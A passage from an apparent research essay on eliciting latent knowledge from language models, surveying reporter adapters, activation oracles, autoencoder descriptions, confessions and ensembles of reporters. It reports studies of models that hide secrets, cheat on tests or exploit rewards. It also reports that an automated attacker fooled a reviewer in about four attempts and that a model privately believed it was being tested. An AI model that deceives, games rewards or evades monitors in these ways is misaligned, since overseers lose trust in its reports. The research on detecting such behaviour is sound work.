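The last two rows of the table show that accuracy falls when the boundary between reporter and assistant is strict. If the adapter is on while the model rereads the conversation, it alters the activations, and the reporter works from internal states that the assistant never had. If the adapter comes on only for the review, those states are exactly the assistant's own, as they would be with ARC's frozen predictor, but overall accuracy drops from 96.0 to 84.8 percent. With training data from the quirky model itself and no training examples about exploiting rewards, it drops from 96.0 to 87.3 percent. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four review instructions, so small differences mean little, but these drops are large.

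With the strict boundary, developers can penalize the adapter's size without also penalizing the assistant's knowledge, and they can limit which layers' activations the adapter uses. The size penalty still has the same weakness as before, because a small adapter may activate the frozen network's model of reviewers as easily as its representation of the truth.

### How much the reviewer takes from the text

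Dietz and colleagues tried to measure how much their adapters rely on surface clues. They trained Gemma-3-12B to review its own responses, then swapped the system prompts in the test, so that responses to the neutral prompt appeared under the biased one and vice versa. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points. When they repeated this with a Gemma adapter trained and tested on responses written by a Qwen model, accuracy fell by 4.5 points.

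Gemma has no access to the reasoning behind Qwen's responses, so the researchers attribute the 4.5 points to surface clues and post-hoc guesses, and the remaining 4.7 points to Gemma's access to its own reasoning. This split is a rough estimate, because the two sets of responses may differ in other ways, such as how obvious their faults are. The researchers also suggest training the adapter to report the model's intentions before it is given the response. This would be a more convincing test, because there would be no finished answer to judge.

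The adapters generalized well to most topics they had not seen in training, but not to made-up statistics. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. If they are right, there is no latent knowledge for a reporter to find in those cases. The reviewer also sometimes described the quirk correctly in its written review, but argued that using it was legitimate and still passed the response.

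Users can also manipulate the reviewer. None of 30 attempts to make the main model produce harmful content fooled the reviewer, but an automated attacker that targeted the reviewer directly succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding a sentence in which the model notes that someone is jailbreaking it protected Qwen through 50 further attempts, but none of the wordings protected Gemma. In the vault, the search for good plans would put similar pressure on the reporter by favouring any plan that the reporter wrongly passes.

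### A second model that reads activations

Using a decoder as the reporter separates it more cleanly from the model it reports on. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations, and fine-tuned a language model to do it. Karvonen and colleagues trained such decoders on more varied data and called them activation oracles.

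The target model reads some text, and the researchers copy its activations from one layer. They then give the oracle a prompt with a placeholder for each copied activation, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?" At each placeholder, they add the copied activation $\mathbf v$ to the oracle's own activation $\mathbf h$ in an early layer:

$$\mathbf h' = \mathbf h + \|\mathbf h\|\,\frac{\mathbf v}{\|\mathbf v\|}.$$

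The scaling gives the addition the same length as $\mathbf h$, whichever layer $\mathbf v$ came from. The oracle is a copy of the target with a trained adapter, while the target stays fixed.

The training data consist of about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the target's system prompt, such as what tone it specifies. Others are yes-or-no questions made from existing classification datasets, including whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the text that produced the activations, which needs no labels. Training took 10 hours of processor time for a model with 8 billion weights.

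Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, the model followed an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method of that kind. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the model's outputs did better than the oracle. The oracles also often guess wrong, and because nobody trained them to express uncertainty, a guess looks the same as a confident answer.

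### A human simulator inside the decoder

An oracle starts as a complete language model, so it has its own model of how people think. It could use the activations to reconstruct the text, then answer as a person reading that text would. Given the activations of a model that has just read the deceived guard's log, it might recover the words "the diamond is safe" and give that as its answer, even if the activations also contained information about the theft. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that this reconstruction, called text inversion, makes oracles hard to evaluate, because an oracle that relies on it can score as well as one that reads the model's conclusions.

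One control is to ask for facts that the text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues adapted the PersonaQA test, fine-tuning models on invented facts about 100 people, such as each person's favourite food. They gave a model only the words "My name is" and a name, then passed its activations to an oracle. The oracle was a copy of the model from before this fine-tuning, so its own weights didn't contain the facts either.

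Oracles with the full training answered about 14 percent of the questions correctly for the open models, compared with about 5 percent for an untrained copy. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35 percent correctly. An earlier team's decoders had not done significantly better than chance. The highest possible score is unclear, since linear probes reached only 25 percent on a related dataset. The fine-tuned models answered over 80 percent of open-ended questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance when asked yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

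So some information passes from the activations to the answer without going through the text. The control doesn't show which source an oracle uses when the text suggests a different answer, as it does in the vault. Researchers could test this by putting a false claim about one of the invented people in the prompt and checking whether the oracle repeats it or gives the fact the model had learned. Even then, the oracle might be reading the target's prediction of what people would say, which is also in the activations.

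Some of ARC's penalties make sense again with a decoder, because the target can't change to satisfy them:

- Developers can charge for the depth of the layer that supplies the activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained on layers at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the target's depth, so one oracle can already answer from each.
- They can ask many questions about the same activations and penalize answers that clash. Training can no longer remove the clash by making the predictor forget something.
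- They can swap in activations from a related model that lacks the relevant fact. If the answer stays the same, the oracle didn't get it from the activations.

The size and time penalties are no more useful here than in an ordinary assistant, because the oracle is a complete language model. It would be easier to penalize the size of a small decoder built from scratch, but such a decoder could hardly answer open-ended questions.

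*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes better conversational data, activations from several layers at once, training text that the target wrote, and stronger injection of the activations. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task that needs no labels.

### Descriptions without labels

One such task is to describe an activation well enough for another model to rebuild it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the target model, one to turn an activation into a short text and the other to turn that text back into an activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. No person labels the descriptions, so there are no labelling mistakes for a human simulator to copy.

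But the training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. A false sentence gets the full reward if the second model can recover the activation from it. Leaving out something important can also lower the reward only slightly. Suppose an activation has a squared length of 100, and the part that represents the theft contributes 1. A description that captures everything except the theft loses only one percent of the squared length, even though the theft may be the only thing we want to know about.

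In practice, the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they showed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods, which seems necessary because nothing in the training loss requires the descriptions to be accurate.

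Anthropic's interpretability team now works partly on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitoring their outputs and written reasoning is less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations.

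### Separate rewards in the same weights

The confessions method from Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI uses separate rewards for a model's answer and its confession, but trains the same weights on both. The model writes the confession after its answer, and the reward for the confession depends only on whether it is honest about that answer. Suppose a model writes code that cheats on its tests and earns a reward of 1. If a single grade covered both the code and the confession, the model could lose that reward by admitting the cheating. With separate grades, it keeps the 1 for the code and earns another 1 for admitting that it cheated, so training no longer gives it a reason to hide the cheating.

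Dietz and colleagues report that the confessions rarely missed misbehaviour. They also describe self-report fine-tuning, a related method in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted hidden objectives. ELK needs this kind of generalization from easy cases to hard ones.

However, a separate reward doesn't give the grader more information. If the grader wrongly believes the code is sound, an honest confession looks false and loses its reward. Training on such cases would teach the model to confess what the grader already suspects, which makes the confession another human simulator. The same weights produce the answer and the confession, so ARC's penalties on the reporter's weights again have no separate part to apply to, and training the confession can also change the answers. Developers could still penalize contradictions between an answer and its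 confession, or between confessions in similar cases.

Evaluation-conditioned training tries to deal with the uninformed grader by describing the evaluator in the prompt. When the model is used, the prompt describes a better judge than any in the training prompts. In the addition experiment above, the models with matching descriptions accepted more wrong sums when the prompt described a more suggestible evaluator, while the comparison models hardly reacted to the description.

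Harris and colleagues also tried this on political writing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and stated the slant in each prompt. They then gave it new questions with the description "UNBIASED", which it hadn't seen in training. An AI judge rated 64.8 percent of its paired responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent for a model trained without descriptions and 49.4 percent for one trained with shuffled descriptions. The original model scored 82.0 percent with the same instruction, though it refused more often. The method therefore reduced the effect of biased training data but didn't make the model more even-handed than the original.

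The idea is attractive for ELK because a perfect imitation of a judge who knows everything the network knows would give the same answers as a direct translator. But no such judge appears in training, so the model has to extrapolate. Suppose the training judges watch one, two or five cameras, and the model is then given a description of a judge who knows what really happened. The model might use its own knowledge of the theft, or it might answer like a judge with ten cameras, whom a careful thief could still fool. Harris and colleagues raise a similar objection themselves, that a model may treat a description as a clue to which evaluators its developers really have, and discount a description of an evaluator nobody could supply. They still expect the model to give the description some weight.

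Their addition experiment also had help that ELK doesn't allow. Every 50 steps, they tested the model with a stricter evaluator than any used in training, and used the results to decide which saved version to keep. Scoring that test requires knowing the correct sums, but developers wouldn't know the correct answer about a theft that nobody has noticed.

### Many reporters and one alarm

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues described what they would do if they were given a powerful AI and had little time to prepare. They would train many reporting heads with different penalties and treat a plan as problematic if any head reported tampering. They would penalize some heads for relying on variables computed late, and others for a mixture of size, specificity and time. They would also vary the architecture, the training algorithm and the people who supply the labels, and add a small amount of extremely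 carefully labeled data.

They listen to a minority of heads because a head that does well in training and fails later has most likely become something like a human simulator. Such a head misses tampering that a person would miss, so if one head reports a danger that people can't see, it is probably right. This reasoning would fail if training rewarded any head for raising alarms or simply for disagreeing with the others.

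The rule also increases false alarms. The best adapter in the quirky-model test wrongly flagged 4.7 percent of clean responses. If ten such reporters erred independently, at least one would raise a false alarm on about 38 percent of clean responses. The benefit depends on independence too. Ten independent reporters that each catch half of all thefts would together miss about one in a thousand, but ten that simulate the same guard would all miss the same half.

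To make simulation harder, Christiano and colleagues would train some reporters on data held out from the predictor's training, so that the predictor cannot reliably infer what the human evaluators can detect. This can work only partly for a language model, because it has already learned a great deal about what people notice during pre-training. Developers could still keep a particular team's inspection methods and past judgements out of the pre-training text, then have that team label the reporter's data.

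Researchers have tested pieces of this advice on language models. Canavan and colleagues combined several probes on frozen base models, but this only partly protected the probes from following a misleading feature. In Roger and colleagues' tampering benchmarks, the technique that worked best differed between datasets, which gives some support for training several kinds of reporter. Neither group tested ARC's full mixture of penalties together with held-out evaluators. A developer can run such a test with fairly little compute by training dozens of adapters on one frozen assistant, each with a different penalty, and running them all on the same conversation.

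Christiano and colleagues thought their combination of approaches might plausibly work in practice for straightforward cases such as the vault, but they expected these approaches to "almost certainly break down" in models large enough to learn or optimize internally.
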